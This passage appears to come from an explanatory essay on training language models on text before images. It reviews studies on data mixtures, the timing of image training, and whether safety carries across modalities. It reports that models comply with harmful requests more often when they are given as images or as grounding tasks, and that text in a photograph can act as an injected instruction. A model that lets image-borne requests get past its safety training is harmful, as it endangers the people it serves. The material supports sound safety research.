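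Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, used two stages to add images to a language model already trained on text. They first trained only the projector, on a million captioned pictures, and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. They then fine-tuned the model on 3.5 million examples of instructions and answers, about two million with pictures and 1.5 million with text only. They included the text-only examples partly because the model also had to learn to follow instructions.

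*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that a ready-made vision encoder, though convenient, performed worse than one trained from scratch alongside an already trained language model. The gap was mostly on questions about charts, printed text and visual detail.

### Which text prepares a model for pictures

Han and colleagues also tested whether the choice of text affects how well a model later learns to use images. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, gave every model the same training with images, and compared the models' answers to questions about images.

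A little text describing visible things was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Text that involves reasoning, such as computer code, mathematics and science, kept improving the results until it made up about three quarters of the total. The best of 24 mixtures contained about 60 percent reasoning and 15 percent visual description. But the differences were small. The best mixture scored 32.7 percent and the worst 30.7, and the researchers used one random seed throughout.

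A larger test supports the result. Han and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on more reasoning text and less visual description scored 38.64 percent on questions about images, compared with 37.32 percent for the other. It also did slightly better on language.

Reasoning text helped mainly with problems such as counting objects or interpreting a scientific diagram. Recognising what is in a picture depended more on the encoder and on later training with images. Varied web text helped models notice small objects, perhaps because it names many different things. Han and colleagues also found that models can answer some visual questions from the wording alone, so part of the benefit may be better guessing.

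For Samu's family, this would mean adding arithmetic and simple programs to the fairy tales instead of typing long descriptions of the kitchen. One caregiver would need almost 800 years to read 30 billion tokens, and nobody has shown that the same mixture works with the small amount of text a family could check.

### Pictures from the start or later

Training on text first can reduce the amount of training with pictures that a model needs. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compared a model first trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text with models trained on text and pictures together from the beginning. The model trained on text first was ahead initially. The others caught up on picture captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed training. They needed up to a trillion tokens to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix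 text with pictures.

This comparison includes only the mixed training and leaves out the training on the 2 trillion tokens of text. Shukor and colleagues' main finding, that a separate image encoder has no inherent advantage, is about network design, and the models they compared to reach it all learned from pictures from the start.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, tests the timing more directly. Each model received a trillion tokens in total, but the researchers delayed the first pictures by between zero and 800 billion tokens. The later the pictures came, the worse the models did on most visual tests. But a later start also meant less picture training, which fell from 500 billion tokens with no delay to 100 billion with the longest delay.

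In a larger experiment, the researchers trained two 13.5-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens each, with the same amount of picture training. One received pictures throughout, while the other received only text for the first 60 percent of its training and then a higher concentration of pictures.

| First pictures | Visual understanding | Language |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 41.42% | 52.86% |
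| After 60 percent of training | 40.66% | 51.78% |

With the delay, the model did about one percentage point worse on each measure. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so some of that difference could be chance. Starting with text alone therefore seems to do little lasting damage to a model's use of still pictures, if it later gets as many pictures as it would have otherwise.

The paper also describes an effect it calls "vision laziness". The researchers took models trained on different amounts of text and gave each the same further training with pictures. The more text a model had been trained on, the less active its visual parts were and the less it attended to the picture when answering. This could explain why some models make elementary mistakes about what a picture shows. Lower activity is not itself a mistake, though, since a model trained on more text may need the picture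 less.

The researchers also tried teaching text, picture understanding and picture generation one after another, in all six possible orders. Every order did worse on visual tests than teaching all three together, including those that began with pictures, as children do. Mixing in some of the earlier material helped only a little. Caregivers who add a second channel should therefore keep the first one in use.

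### Whether later pictures improve what the model knows from text

A learner might use pictures well and still be no better at imagining things from words. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested this with short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order. A model had to count the shapes of each kind. Counting was easy from the finished drawing, but from the program alone the model had to work out which lines belonged together and at what angles they met.

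One study compared two language models with versions to which developers had later added vision. Given only the program for a drawing, the versions with vision did no better than the originals, although they did well when shown the drawing itself. Their internal activity also contained no more information about the shapes than that of the originals.

A different kind of training did help. Singh and colleagues trained a copy of one model to match, given only the program, the internal activity the original produced when given both the program and the drawing. The copy then counted shapes better from programs, even for drawings more complex than those used in training, although its training never included the correct counts. The ordinary method had not required the model to connect the two channels in this way.

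A model may make that connection more readily if it trains on pictures from the start. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of material with pictures. Average scores on 16 text tests stayed about the same, but the models got better at spatial problems given entirely in words. Singh and colleagues used different models and tests, so the two results do not prove that timing made the difference.

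Including images early in training does not seem to harm a model's language ability much. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on text and silent video frames predicted ordinary web text slightly better than one trained on the same text alone. Adding captioned pictures made its predictions slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the unusual style of captions.

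### How caregivers would check the pictures

Adding images late makes supervision easier because it takes far fewer pictures. Han and colleagues used about three million, which a caregiver could check in ten months of full-time work at two seconds each. The Meta and Oxford researchers used about 350 million captioned pictures, which would take 97 years at the same pace. The real saving is smaller, though, because Han and colleagues used a ready-made encoder that had already learned from unchecked web pictures.

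Two seconds may also be too short. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tests models on everyday situations where the danger is often in a small visual detail. Replacing the pictures with captions did not make two models safer and helped a third only slightly, because the captions tended to leave out those details. A caregiver who relied on written summaries would probably miss the same details.

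Pictures also weaken the protection of an input reserved for caregivers. If a father sends a photograph of a street, a stranger's words on a poster in it reach the system labeled as his.

### Whether good conduct carries over to pictures

Good habits learned from text can survive much further training on text, but they are less reliable when a request comes as a picture instead of text. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) compares how often three models complied with harmful requests when their prompts included written safety guidance.

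| Model | Request in text | Request in an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

The test used only 100 samples, but all three models did worse with images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reviews earlier studies with the same pattern and concludes that safety training in one modality does not automatically extend to another.

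The form of the task can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 78 percent of harmful requests when they were questions about a picture, but only 9.7 percent when it had to mark where something was in the picture. After fine-tuning on safety examples, it refused more than 90 percent of both. The gap can be fixed, but a caregiver who tested the learner only with questions would not notice it.

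Some safety checkers, models whose only job is to judge whether material is harmful, generalize much better to kinds of input left out of their safety training. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a checker for text, pictures, video and sound. When the researchers left each kind out of its safety training in turn, the checker scored an average of 79.4 out of 100 on the missing kind, compared with 81.8 on the kinds it had trained on. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports that checkers given safety training only in text outperformed comparable models on pictures with text in six of seven settings.

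These checkers started from models that could already process pictures, so they could connect a written lesson about knives with a photograph of a knife. A learner on Bátfai's plan would be taught conduct before it saw any pictures, an order that neither study tested.

A model's internal activity may explain why the results differ. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) identifies a single direction that models use to judge a request unsafe, whether the evidence is in the words or the picture. Strengthening the parts of the picture that pointed towards "unsafe" could also make models catch dangers they had missed. In those cases, the models could already judge the danger but had given too little weight to the picture. Caregivers might therefore not have to reteach good conduct from the beginning, but they would have to teach the learner to recognise familiar dangers by sight.

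### Touch and movement

These studies leave most of the learner's other gaps untested. The experiments on timing used still pictures, and the Meta and Oxford researchers say video and sound remain open questions. Fine-tuning on ratings can teach a model that people connect "kick" with the leg, but not how to keep its balance while kicking a ball.

Tong and colleagues came closest to studying movement. They trained models on video along with navigation commands written as text, and the models learned to predict what a camera would show after each move. Most of this ability came from ordinary video, so a learner might not need many recordings of its own movements. But these models had video from the start of their training, and they predicted views without controlling a body.

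Robots may still get much of the information they need from words. *HazardArena* (2026) tests a model that judges whether a robot's next action is safe. With text alone, the model caught most unsafe actions. Adding the camera picture cut its false alarms roughly in half, from 30 to 15 percent in the smaller version. The model was unreliable with the picture alone. The test did not include touch.

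A direct test would give two copies of a model touch sensors and a movable arm, one from the beginning and the other after a long text-only stage, with the same amount of practice for both. To supervise them, a caregiver would have to watch their arms move. She can read a message or look at a photograph, but a list of fingertip pressure readings would mean very little to her.
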